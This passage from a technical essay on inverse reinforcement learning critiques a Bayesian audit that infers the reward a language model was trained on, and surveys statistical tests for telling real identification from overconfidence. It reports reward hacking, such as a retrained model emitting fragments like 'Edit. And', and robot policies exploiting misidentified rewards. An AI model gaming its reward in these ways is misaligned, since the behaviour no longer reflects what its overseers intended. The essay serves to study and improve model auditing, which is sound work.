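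They describe a person as a pair of a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. To help the observer, they assume it already knows the person's policy perfectly. A pair is compatible with the policy if applying the planner to the reward gives that policy.

Their first result is that every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. The person in the left-side example takes the motorway 62% of the time, and all of these pairs fit:

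| Planner | Reward difference, motorway minus lane |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann with a left-side habit of +1 | −0.5 |
| Boltzmann with no habit | 0.5 |
| Boltzmann in reverse, favouring the worse option | −0.5 |
| Taps left 62% of the time whatever the reward | Any |

An assistant that acts under this ambiguity could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy an assistant might follow, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since the planner may behave differently in each.

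Results of this type usually stop holding once we prefer simple explanations, so the second step considers simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so a description of the pair is also a description of the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards together with a reward of zero, or a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than these. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also gives a pair that produces the same behaviour and is about as simple as the original, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

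The third step is that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong each bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about rationality also differ between cultures, and even in the same person at different times, so choosing one set requires information that the policy doesn't contain. People have also looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

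One good reply is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that in a contrived language the true pair could be the shortest program. Their result covers languages in which the extra lines add at most c bits, for some c that we consider small. But even a few bits can matter quite a lot, because a simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit. With c = 10, it could still favour the true pair over a degenerate one by about 1,000 to 1.

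The conjecture is also the weakest part of the argument. If a person's brain contains something like a reward and a planner, the shortest description of their behaviour might include both. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and the simplicity prior would not favour either. The reward would still be unidentified, but this is a milder failure than favouring the wrong one.

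Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People regularly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and infer that they don't come from observation alone. An algorithm could start from such assumptions and learn the rest. They mention a promising first attempt, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

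Even a very informative experiment needs an assumption of this sort. If the app swapped the two roads at random and the analyst recorded their positions, the person would choose the motorway 62% of the time when it was on the left and 18% when it was on the right. These frequencies fit a reward difference of −0.5 and a pull of 1 towards the left, and they rule out most alternatives. But someone who enjoyed tapping on the left, with a reward of 1, would behave in exactly the same way. That explanation is implausible for buttons on a screen, but the question is harder when a driver resolves every evening to take the lane and takes the motorway every morning, because we can't tell from the record of their trips whether the morning choice is a preference or a lapse.

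## Repeated updates used to audit a language model

Researchers can't observe a driver's real reward, but when they train a language model on a known reward, they can compare it with what IRL infers. In *Alignment Auditor* (ICLR 2026), Bou and colleagues did this in five rounds and took the narrowing of the posterior as evidence that they were identifying the reward.

### How the audit works

Bou and colleagues started with six small open models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to about a billion parameters, and later added the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Each model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings with toxicity scores. A classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, and reinforcement learning rewarded low scores, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. On a set of high-risk prompts, between 12%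 and 26% of the original models' continuations were toxic. After training, 2% or less were toxic for most models. They call the trained model the expert and the original one the baseline.

Each model generated one sampled continuation of about 20 tokens for each prompt. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which are standardised averages of the language model's internal states. The weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and equal variances. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, with the expert's continuation counted as preferred in every pair. A mean-field approximation replaces the posterior, and each round's approximation becomes the prior for the next.

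### What the pairs can reveal

This likelihood looks odd at first, because nobody chose between the two continuations. But there is a good justification for it. Training maximises the average reward minus κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. If the reference is the baseline, the policy that does this best is

π_E(o | p) ∝ π_B(o | p) × exp(R*(o) / κ)

where π_E(o | p) and π_B(o | p) are the probabilities that the expert and the baseline continue prompt p with text o. Now suppose we see continuations A and B, one from each model, and have to guess which is the expert's. By Bayes' theorem,

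P(A is the expert's) = σ((R*(A) − R*(B)) / κ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1/κ. So if training reached its optimum, the pairs carry exactly the information that the audit assumes, and unlimited pairs would determine, up to scale, the differences in true reward between continuations of the same prompt.

In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and Bou and colleagues sampled in a way that drops unlikely tokens, so the inferred reward also reflects any other difference between the two models, such as a change in style. There is some sign of this in the results for Llama-3.2-1B, where the inferred reward gets 75% of pairs right. If 26% of the baseline's continuations were toxic and none of the expert's were, a reward that depended only on whether a text was toxic would get 63% right (all of the 26% and half of the rest). If the pairs resemble the high-risk prompts, the inferred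 reward must also depend on something else, which could be finer gradations in the classifier's score or side effects of training.

Anything the expert and the baseline have in common cancels out of the formula. If both models flatter the user to the same degree, the pairs contain no information about flattery, however many there are. The audit can therefore recover only what the extra training rewarded, which is much less than what a model is "truly trying to achieve". It also requires access to the baseline, which an outside auditor may not have.

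Bou and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear reward may be too simple for complex behaviour and that weak features can hide the structure of the task. They add that their results may not carry over to other settings, because they used a classifier as the ground truth and tested only small and medium-sized models. The classifier is a separate neural network with its own features, so a weighted sum of Llama's features probably can't reproduce it exactly. In that case, the posterior would settle on a pseudo-true reward even with perfect inference.

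### The case for the audit

The results look strong. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant and the mutual information (the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the reward) both fell in every round. Accuracy on pairs rose and calibration errors fell. The final reward also separated toxic from non-toxic single texts with an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.92. On a second task, with a helpfulness score as the true reward, both models reached an AUC of 0.70.

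Bou and colleagues tested whether the posterior could help flag untrustworthy inputs by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and trying to detect the affected outputs. The classifier's toxicity score was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55–0.58. The AUC was 0.63–0.71 using the mean of the inferred reward and 0.86–0.88 using its posterior variance.

They also retrained the baseline with the posterior mean as the reward. With the reward from the first round, the model hacked the reward by producing fragments that avoided toxic words, and one continuation was just "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, the outputs were fluent and mostly on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. This is the best evidence in the paper because it shows how the reward affects the model's behavior, rather than how certain the posterior is.

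None of the calculations below come from Bou and colleagues, and some need assumptions about details that the paper leaves out.

### A log-determinant that can't rise

Bou and colleagues treat a rise in the log-determinant as a warning that the data conflict or the reward model is wrong. But when each round's optimisation succeeds, their algorithm can't produce a rise. At the optimum, the variance v of a weight satisfies

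1/v_new = 1/v_old + β² × Σ E[p(1 − p)] x²

where the sum runs over the pairs in the round, x is the difference between the two continuations in that feature, and p is the modelled probability of the expert's continuation. The expectation is over the new approximate posterior. None of the terms in the sum can be negative, so every weight's variance falls in every round, or at worst stays the same.

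An exact posterior can widen in a later round, and Bou and colleagues hoped that such widening would serve as a warning. But they replaced the posterior with independent normal distributions after every round, which made widening impossible. If they had labelled the continuations in each pair by coin toss, the posterior would still have narrowed five rounds in a row, and probably faster.

The fall in mutual information adds little to this, since it comes from the same narrowing distribution.

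### How far each weight narrowed

A log-determinant of −897 sounds like a great deal of narrowing, but it is a sum over all the weights. Suppose that the number of features equals the width of each model's internal states, which would be 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing by these numbers gives the average log-variance of a weight, and half of that gives the logarithm of a typical standard deviation:

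| Model and task | Log-determinant | Per feature | Typical SD of a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | −897 | −0.44 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity | −1285 | −0.31 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness | −778 | −0.38 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | −1184 | −0.29 | 0.87 |

If each weight had a prior standard deviation of 1, a typical 95% interval for the smaller model on the toxicity task shrank from ±1.96 to ±1.57 over five rounds. The intervals for some weights may have narrowed much more than this, and others hardly at all. But on these assumptions, the audit's posterior barely narrowed, even though mean-field inference tends to make the intervals too short.

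The larger model's posterior narrowed less per feature on both tasks, if both models started from the same prior variance. This may be because its predictions are more decisive, which makes p(1 − p) smaller, so each pair adds less precision. The larger model's reward may well be better, since it classifies single toxic texts much more accurately, but the log-determinant isn't evidence of that.

### Five rounds against one

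Bou and colleagues also compared their five-round procedure with a single round on the toxicity task, again with Llama-3.2-1B:

| | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Mutual information, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

The paper concludes that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space". Whether the comparison between sequential updates and a single round is meaningful depends on which data the single round used, and the paper doesn't specify that.

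Suppose first that it used only a fifth of the pairs, like the first of the five rounds. With 2,048 features and a prior variance of 1, a log-determinant of −196 means that these pairs added about 0.10 to the precision of a typical weight. Five times as many pairs would add about 0.50, giving a log-determinant of −2,048 × ln 1.5, or about −830, which is close to the −897 in the table. The extra narrowing would then come simply from having more data, and a single batch of all the pairs should have produced about the same figure.

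The accuracies suggest that the single round used all the pairs. Bou and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the five rounds to 0.752, so the first of those rounds should have scored lower, but the single-round fit scored 0.760. If both procedures used the same pairs, exact updates would have given them the same posterior. The formula for the variances implies that mean-field updates should also have given them nearly the same log-determinant, unless the predicted probabilities were very different.

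The gap of about 700 would then come from the calculation. The five-round fit had 15,000 optimisation steps, 3,000 per round, while a single round with the same settings had only 3,000 and may have stopped too early. Mistakenly counting every pair five times would also give about −830, although the published algorithm uses each pair in only one round.

Neither explanation supports the conclusion about non-identifiability. The rounds are equal parts of one dataset, with the same two models and the same kind of prompt. Splitting the data doesn't add a new kind of question, so if changing the reward in some direction doesn't affect the likelihood of the whole dataset, it doesn't affect the likelihood of any round either.

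### Accuracy and calibration

The pairwise accuracy and calibration figures are inconsistent. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). When a prediction favours the wrong continuation, the gap is at least 0.5, so its square is at least 0.25. The five-round reward for Llama-3.2-1B gets 24.8% of pairs wrong, so its Brier score should be at least 0.062, but Bou and colleagues report 0.053. The same problem affects the single-round fit, the larger model and both models on the helpfulness task.

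The two figures may come from different probabilities. The paper mentions Platt scaling, which passes scores through a fitted logistic curve to improve calibration. If every pair lists the expert's continuation first, the right answer is always the same, and the curve can get a good Brier score by pushing all the probabilities towards 1. This would also explain why the median entropy of the pairwise predictions is close to zero by the third round, even though the final reward gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong. The pairwise calibration results are weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

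The single-text results are more informative. With the larger model, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.094 to 0.052 on the toxicity task but rose from 0.056 to 0.071 on the helpfulness task. Even perfect calibration on texts like the training data wouldn't show that the individual weights were right.

### Uncertainty about unusual text

Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the posterior variance of the reward and the distance of a text's features from the training data. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. They take this result as confirmation that the model is aware of its own uncertainty.

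For a linear reward with independent weights, the variance is

Var[R(o)] = v₁φ₁² + v₂φ₂² + …

where φₖ is the value of feature k and vₖ is the posterior variance of its weight. If the standardised features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is φ₁² + φ₂² + …, which is the same sum without the variances. The two quantities are perfectly correlated under the prior, before the learner has seen a single pair, because all the prior variances are equal.

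Learning can only lower this correlation. With independent, normally distributed features, the correlation equals the mean of the vₖ divided by the square root of the mean of their squares. Posterior variances with a spread of about 15% around their mean would give 0.989. A language model's real features are strongly correlated, so the match isn't guaranteed, but a good part of the result comes from the form of the model.

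The same effect probably explains part of the keyword test's result. An irrelevant keyword makes a text unusual, and unusual features increase the variance even if the method has learned nothing about the reward. The toxicity classifier is also a weak baseline, since it was not designed to detect irrelevant words. A fairer baseline would be distance from the training data alone. If that also reached an AUC of about 0.87, the posterior would have added nothing. Flagging unusual text is still useful to an auditor, because an inferred reward is less trustworthy on such text.

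### Retraining on the inferred reward

The retraining experiment used only the posterior mean, so the posterior's width had no effect on training. If the round-1 posterior were a hundred times narrower around the same mean, the model would still learn to write fragments. The experiment therefore tests only the mean. The mean improved and the posterior narrowed over the rounds because both changes depend on the amount of data. A run that penalised outputs with a high reward variance would have tested the width as well.

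An earlier experiment by part of the same team shows that successful retraining doesn't require a posterior. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used max-margin IRL, which returns a single reward that separates the expert's outputs from worse ones as widely as possible. For a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% before toxicity training to 6.7% after training with the original reward and 6.2% with the inferred one. For the 410-million-parameter model, training with either reward lowered it from 23.7% to about 22%.

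Retraining also starts from the same baseline and uses the same kind of prompts, so it can't distinguish between rewards that agree in that setting. Bou and colleagues judge its success by comparing it with training on the true reward, which a real auditor wouldn't have. An auditor could compare the retrained model with the expert instead, and fragments like those from round 1 would be obvious without any comparison.

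### Other inferred objectives

Most other work on IRL for language models uses the inferred reward for training. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues also use a Bayesian method, but to align a model with human feedback. They object that existing methods learn only the difference in reward between a chosen and a rejected text, so they try to model the reward of each text directly. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward from an expert's reasoning, partly so that developers can combine it with other rewards to teach new skills. The scale of a reward matters when it is combined with others, and in the audit's setting that scale depends on κ, which an observer may not know.

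*IR³* (2026) is closer to the audit. It reconstructs the reward of a model trained on human feedback, then decomposes that reward to find the features responsible for reward hacking. Accurate predictions are not enough for this, because rewards that fit equally well can attribute the same outputs to different features.

To examine the ambiguity directly, Joselowitz and colleagues trained a reward for 60 epochs (passes of training) and kept the version from each one. Eight of the 60 versions classified toxic text about equally well but assigned it very different rewards. Some gave large negative rewards to toxic text, and others gave large positive rewards to harmless text. They see this variety as a strength, because each version may reflect a different human preference, and a practitioner can choose among them.

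Some of these differences may not reflect different preferences. Adding a constant to a reward can turn one that "penalises toxicity" into one that "rewards harmlessness", although it still ranks all texts in the same order. In one poorly performing case, toxic sentences had an average reward of 406.15 and non-toxic ones 407.34, so almost all of each average was an arbitrary constant. Successive versions from a single training run aren't independent samples, so their spread is weak evidence of how many other rewards would fit.

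In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) instead try to shrink the set of rewards that fit. Their method finds pairs of outputs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires the reward to favour the expert's output in those pairs by a larger margin. They prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of acceptable rewards, and infer that the set's distance from the true reward can't increase.

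That inference fails if the extra constraints exclude the true reward. Patel and colleagues generated their pairs by sampling from an expert and a baseline, so the expert's output will sometimes be more toxic. The true reward scores the baseline's output higher in such a pair, so requiring a larger margin in the expert's favor pushes the inferred reward away from the true one. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number can't satisfy the constraint either, because it doesn't change which output scores higher.

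Because they knew the true reward, Patel and colleagues could measure this, using the STARC distance:

| Method | AUC on test pairs | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-margin, extra constraints on low-margin pairs | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum-entropy, extra constraints on low-margin pairs | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The constraints improved classification in both cases but moved the reward further from the truth. The paper's text states the opposite, that the version without toxicity labels has the lowest STARC distance. Two other versions, which used toxicity labels to find the errors, came closer to the true reward, with distances of 0.669 and 0.628. But an auditor who has labels for the objective already knows much of what the audit is meant to find. Without labels, the auditor would see a smaller set of acceptable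 rewards and better accuracy, and would have no sign that the inferred reward had moved in the wrong direction.

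## Tests that separate identification from overconfidence

Patel and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could tell that their inferred reward had moved away from it. An auditor who doesn't know the true reward has to use indirect tests. Most of these are easy to run, but each can detect only a particular failure, so passing one is weak evidence against the others.

### Finding flat directions

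The most direct test uses the information matrix, which sums the curvature p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the comparisons and excludes the prior. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the precision that the data add along that direction. If the analyst first scales the features so that every weight has a prior variance of 1, the variance along a direction with eigenvalue λ falls to 1/(1 + λ).

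For 200 near-even choices between the bypass and the old road, the matrix has eigenvalues 100 and 0. The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is the direction in which one weight rises as the other falls, so the analyst can also use the test to choose what to ask next. If half the choices are instead between the motorway and the lane, both eigenvalues are 50. The analyst has to compute the matrix from the comparisons because a mean-field posterior looks the same in both cases.

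When a reward has many features, counting the comparisons is sometimes enough to show that it hasn't been identified. A thousand comparisons produce at most a thousand non-zero eigenvalues, so a reward with 2,048 weights would have at least 1,048 flat directions.

The matrix describes the likelihood only near one point. If the reward were w² × speed, for example, w and −w would always fit equally well, even though the curvature at each could be large. A large eigenvalue also doesn't mean that the data support the right value, because answers chosen by coin flip produce larger eigenvalues than answers that show a clear preference.

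The analyst can find the same flat directions without matrix algebra by refitting under different priors and checking which conclusions change. In the bypass example, moving the prior mean of the speed weight from 0 to 1 raises its posterior mean by 0.50 and lowers that of the quiet weight by 0.50, but moves the posterior mean of their sum by only 0.01. The test covers only the priors the analyst thinks to try, which may all share a restriction, such as having no weight for scenery. A conclusion can also be stable under different priors and still be wrong because the demonstrator model is wrong. After 1,000 choices by the person who taps whatever is on the left, moving the prior mean by 1 shifts the posterior mean by about 0.004, and the sign is still wrong.

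### Copying the data

Lele, Dennis and Lutscher introduced data cloning in 2007 to compute maximum-likelihood estimates with Bayesian software. The analyst copies the dataset K times, treats the copies as independent, and refits the model. With enough copies, the likelihood outweighs the prior wherever the data contain any information. The variance of an identified quantity therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/K, while the variance of an unidentified one levels off above zero.

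These are the variances for the 200 near-even choices between the bypass and the old road. The last column uses the prior of the analyst who assumed that people hardly care about quiet:

| Copies | Both weights rising together | One rising as the other falls | Weight on speed | Weight on speed, tight prior on quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.0291 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.0119 |
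| 100 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.0101 |

The last column shows that the data did not produce the narrow interval for the speed weight, which could be mistaken for a finding with only one copy. If the data had produced it, 100 copies would have reduced the variance to about 0.0003. Instead, the variance levels off near 0.01, the prior variance of the weight on quiet.

Cloning can narrow a posterior by any factor without anyone asking the person another question. The operation is the same as mistakenly counting old answers again in every round, but here the analyst does it on purpose and looks only at the rate of narrowing. The cloned posterior's width measures uncertainty about the reward only after the analyst multiplies its variance by K.

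The calculation also has to keep the correlations between weights, which mean-field inference ignores. Under mean-field inference, the variance of each weight in this example is 1/(1 + 50K), which falls from 0.0196 to 0.0020 to 0.0002 as K grows. Both weights then appear to be identified, though the data identify only their sum. An auditor who cloned the data in a pipeline like that of Bou and colleagues could be falsely reassured in this way.

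Koop, Pesaran and Smith proposed a related check in 2013, which uses larger samples instead of copies. The posterior precision of an identified parameter grows in proportion to the number of observations n, so precision divided by n settles at a positive number, whereas for an unidentified parameter it goes to zero. As the number of choices between the bypass and the old road increases from 200 to 2,000 to 20,000, this ratio for the speed weight falls from 0.0099 to 0.0010 to 0.0001. With half the choices on the motorway or the lane, it stays near 0.25. The analyst can simulate the larger samples before collecting any data. With real data, new observations may include kinds of question that the old ones lacked, which helps learning but makes the growth rate harder to interpret.

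Someone who chooses by coin toss passes both checks, and so does the person who taps on the left.

### Testing the calculation

A good control for any measure of narrowing is to randomize the answers and run the same analysis again. In each comparison, the analyst tosses a coin to decide which option counts as chosen, which destroys the information in the answers. For the person who takes the faster route 90 times out of 100, the randomized answers produce a narrower posterior than the real ones, so narrowness can't be evidence that the person has a reward. Predictive accuracy, however, falls from 90% to around 50%.

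Shuffling tests the accuracy measure more than it tests whether the reward has been identified. Accuracy would also fall for the person who taps on the left, because shuffling removes the pattern produced by a habit as thoroughly as one produced by a preference.

Another quick test is to process the same data in one batch, in sequential rounds, and in the same rounds reordered. Exact updates give the same posterior each time. In the earlier example of discarded correlations, the estimated weight on quiet was −1.8 or 0.0 depending on which round came first, with a standard deviation of 0.14 each time. An analyst can see from this that something is wrong without knowing the true weights. But agreement doesn't show that the calculation is right. Mean-field inference on the 200 bypass choices gives nearly the same overconfident variances whether the data arrive in one batch or four.

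Simulation-based calibration can detect that error by testing the inference on planted rewards. The analyst draws a reward from the prior, simulates answers with the demonstrator model, and runs the inference as if the reward were unknown. The analyst then ranks the planted weight among, for example, 99 draws from the posterior. If the calculation is right, the planted weight and the draws have the same distribution given the answers, so all 100 possible ranks are equally likely. The analyst repeats this many times and plots the ranks. Too many ranks at both ends mean the posterior is too narrow, too many in the middle mean it is too wide, and a slope means it is off-centre.

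With mean-field inference on 200 choices between the bypass and the old road, a nominal 95% interval would contain the planted speed weight only about 37% of the time. A similar coverage test exposed AVRIL's overconfidence.

But a program that ignored the answers and returned the prior would pass perfectly, since the planted rewards do come from the prior. The remedy is to record two further numbers for every planted reward:

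shrinkage = 1 − posterior variance / prior variance

error in standard deviations = |posterior mean − planted value| / posterior standard deviation

Suppose the planted weights are (1, −1) and 200 simulated answers split as expected. For the weight on speed, the results are:

| Choices and calculation | Shrinkage | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass or old road, exact | 0.50 | 1.4 |
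| Bypass or old road, mean-field | 0.98 | 7.1 |
| Half on motorway or lane, exact | 0.97 | 0.2 |

Neither column is enough by itself, because shrinkage can't distinguish the last two rows and the error can be small even when the analyst has learned very little. Across many planted rewards, an analyst wants to see high shrinkage and errors that rarely exceed 2.

The simulated people in these tests all choose according to the assumed model, so a perfect result shows only that the method would work on people who choose that way.

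### Testing the demonstrator model

Posterior predictive checks compare the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The analyst draws rewards from the posterior, simulates a dataset from each, and looks for a statistic whose value in the real data is unusual compared with the simulations.

A statistic that the fit already matches can't reveal that the model is wrong, however large the dataset. Over 200 weeks, the driver who picks a route on Monday and repeats it until Friday takes the motorway on 62% of trips, and the fitted model reproduces that figure exactly. But it also predicts about 376 changes of route from one day to the next within the week, and the record contains none. The person whose liking for speed isn't linear takes the motorway on 62 of 100 everyday trips and 18 of 100 long ones. A linear model fitted to all 200 trips predicts motorway use on 41 of the everyday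 ones, about four standard deviations too low.

Another approach is to test whether any available reward fits the person's behaviour. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer the rationality coefficient β together with the reward weights instead of fixing it in advance. Only the product of β and the weights affects behaviour, so they restrict the weights to length 1. A low β then means that no available reward explains the person's actions well.

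In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a table. Its reward has three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the posterior puts high probability on the right weights at the highest β. After a real person's noisier demonstration, it still concentrates on the right weights, but at a lower β. The robot has no feature for distance from the person's body, so a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person leaves the posterior spread almost evenly over all weights at the lowest values of β. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then ask for clarification or disregard the input.

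For the coin-flipper choosing between routes one unit apart in speed, this makes the same posterior much harder to mistake for an identified reward. With β fixed at 1, the analyst reports a precise weight close to zero. With the weight fixed at length 1, so that here it can only be 1 or −1, the analyst reports that β is probably below 0.4 and that both signs are equally likely.

A low β may mean that the person is careless, doesn't care about any of the features, or cares about something else. A wrong model can also produce a normal β. If the person with the non-linear liking for speed answers only questions about long trips, the linear model fits perfectly. If 90% of the questions are about everyday trips and 10% about long ones, the fitted preference almost vanishes and β falls close to zero. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when a wrong hypothesis explains the input fairly well, the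 robot mistakes the error for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the set of possible rewards grows, and think that only much more, and more varied, human input can solve it.

Comparing the sandwich covariance with the ordinary posterior covariance tests the posterior's width. A large difference means the model is wrong in some way that affects uncertainty. For the Monday-to-Friday driver, the two differ only if the analyst treats each week as one observation, so the analyst can detect the dependence between trips in the same week only by already suspecting it.

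A bagged posterior averages the posteriors fitted to many datasets, each resampled with replacement from the original. It shows how much the conclusion depends on which observations were collected. Suppose the analyst considers only two possibilities, a preference of 1 for the motorway or 1 for the lane, and the person chooses the motorway 55 times out of 100. The ordinary posterior gives the motorway preference a probability of 99.995%, while the bagged posterior gives it about 84%. Even when the model is correct, a bagged posterior has about twice the ordinary variance in large samples if the resampled datasets are the same size as the original. The analyst should therefore use twice the ordinary variance as the baseline.

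The method that performed best in Wu and Martin's comparison also relies on resampling, which it uses to estimate how often the credible region would contain the pseudo-true value at each learning rate. Like the other width corrections, it can't show whether that value is what the person wants.

### Why a bias can pass every test on the same data

Suppose some reward R′, put through the assumed demonstrator model, gives exactly the real distribution of the data. Then for any test that uses only the data and the model,

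P*(test raises an alarm) = P_R′(test raises an alarm)

The right-hand side is the test's false-alarm rate for someone who actually has the reward R′ and chooses according to the model. If the analyst sets that rate at 5%, the test will detect the bias 5% of the time, whether there are a hundred choices or a million.

The left-side habit is a case of this kind when the motorway is always on the left. The predictive checks reproduce every frequency, the fitted β is the same as for someone who really prefers the motorway, and the sandwich and ordinary covariances agree. More sophisticated statistics can't distinguish the person with the habit from the person with the preference, because their records have the same distribution.

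The analyst has to collect the data differently, for example by swapping the two buttons at random. Even then, the analyst has to assume that the person doesn't enjoy tapping on the left.

### Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

An analyst can test the reward itself by inferring it in one environment and using it to predict behaviour in another. The coast reward and the trip reward fit the same behaviour while the road is open, but once it closes, the coast reward predicts that the person will set out on 27% of days and the trip reward predicts 73%. On average, about ten decisions made while the road is closed are enough to favour the right reward over the other by 100 to 1.

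The change has to make the remaining candidates predict different behavior. Paying the person to stay in town would leave both predictions the same, so a correct prediction there would not distinguish the candidates. The rank condition can show whether a new environment will help, and an analyst with a posterior can sample rewards from it and look for an environment in which they predict different behavior. A bias can still go undetected if it persists in the new environment, as the left-side habit would in another city with the same app.

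Sometimes nobody can run the new environment before deploying a system in it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a calculation for this case. Let F be the feasible set, meaning all rewards consistent with the feedback, and let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. They define the uninformativeness of the feedback for an application as

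min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x)

This figure is the loss that even the most cautious policy can't rule out. Suppose the road is closed and F contains only the coast reward and the trip reward. Setting out loses 1 a day under the coast reward, and staying loses 1 a day under the trip reward. The most cautious policy sets out half the time and loses 0.5 a day under either reward. When planning with the road open, the figure is zero. The same ambiguity is therefore harmless when the road is open and serious when it is closed, a difference that can't be seen from an eigenvalue.

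Lazzati and Metelli object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true, without estimating the possible loss. Their own guarantee requires the true reward to be in the set. If the model of the demonstrator is wrong, the set can exclude the true reward, and the calculated loss may then be far too small.

### Training a policy on the inferred reward

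An analyst can test an inferred reward by training a policy on it and judging the policy's behaviour by an independent standard. This is a severe test, because the optimiser searches for whatever the reward overvalues. Bou and colleagues ran this kind of test when they retrained their baseline model.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested reward learning on three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They used the true reward to label the preferred trajectory in each of 52,326 pairs, trained a neural network on these preferences, and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

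| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A weak optimiser could also produce a bad policy from a good reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. On all three tasks, the bad policy, which was trained on that reward, scored higher than the good one. For reaching, the scores were 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one. The fault was therefore in the learned reward rather than the optimiser.

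In most training trajectories for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between them predicted preferences about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward used the signed distance, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, good trajectories were slightly more likely to have high joint speeds, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Both tasks have the same kind of ambiguity as the bypass choices, where speed and quiet always varied together.

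Higher accuracy on test pairs also didn't reliably mean a better reward. Rewards trained on noisy preferences sometimes matched the accuracy of those trained on perfect preferences but produced much worse policies. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy did worse than rewards with 98.5% that were trained on less data. EPIC distance could also be misleading. The rewards from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those from perfect preferences when distance was measured on the trajectories used for reward learning, but further away when it was measured on the states and actions that the policies visited during training.

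Missing features caused an especially large drop in performance. When the feeding reward couldn't depend on the food's position, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy that also lacked the food's position but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. Tien and colleagues also penalised the policy for leaving the training distribution, and performance got worse.

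They fitted single rewards, so the results don't measure how wide a posterior would have been, but they are strong evidence that held-out accuracy doesn't prove identification. Later work studies this problem under the name "reward confusion". *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

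### How low the error has to be

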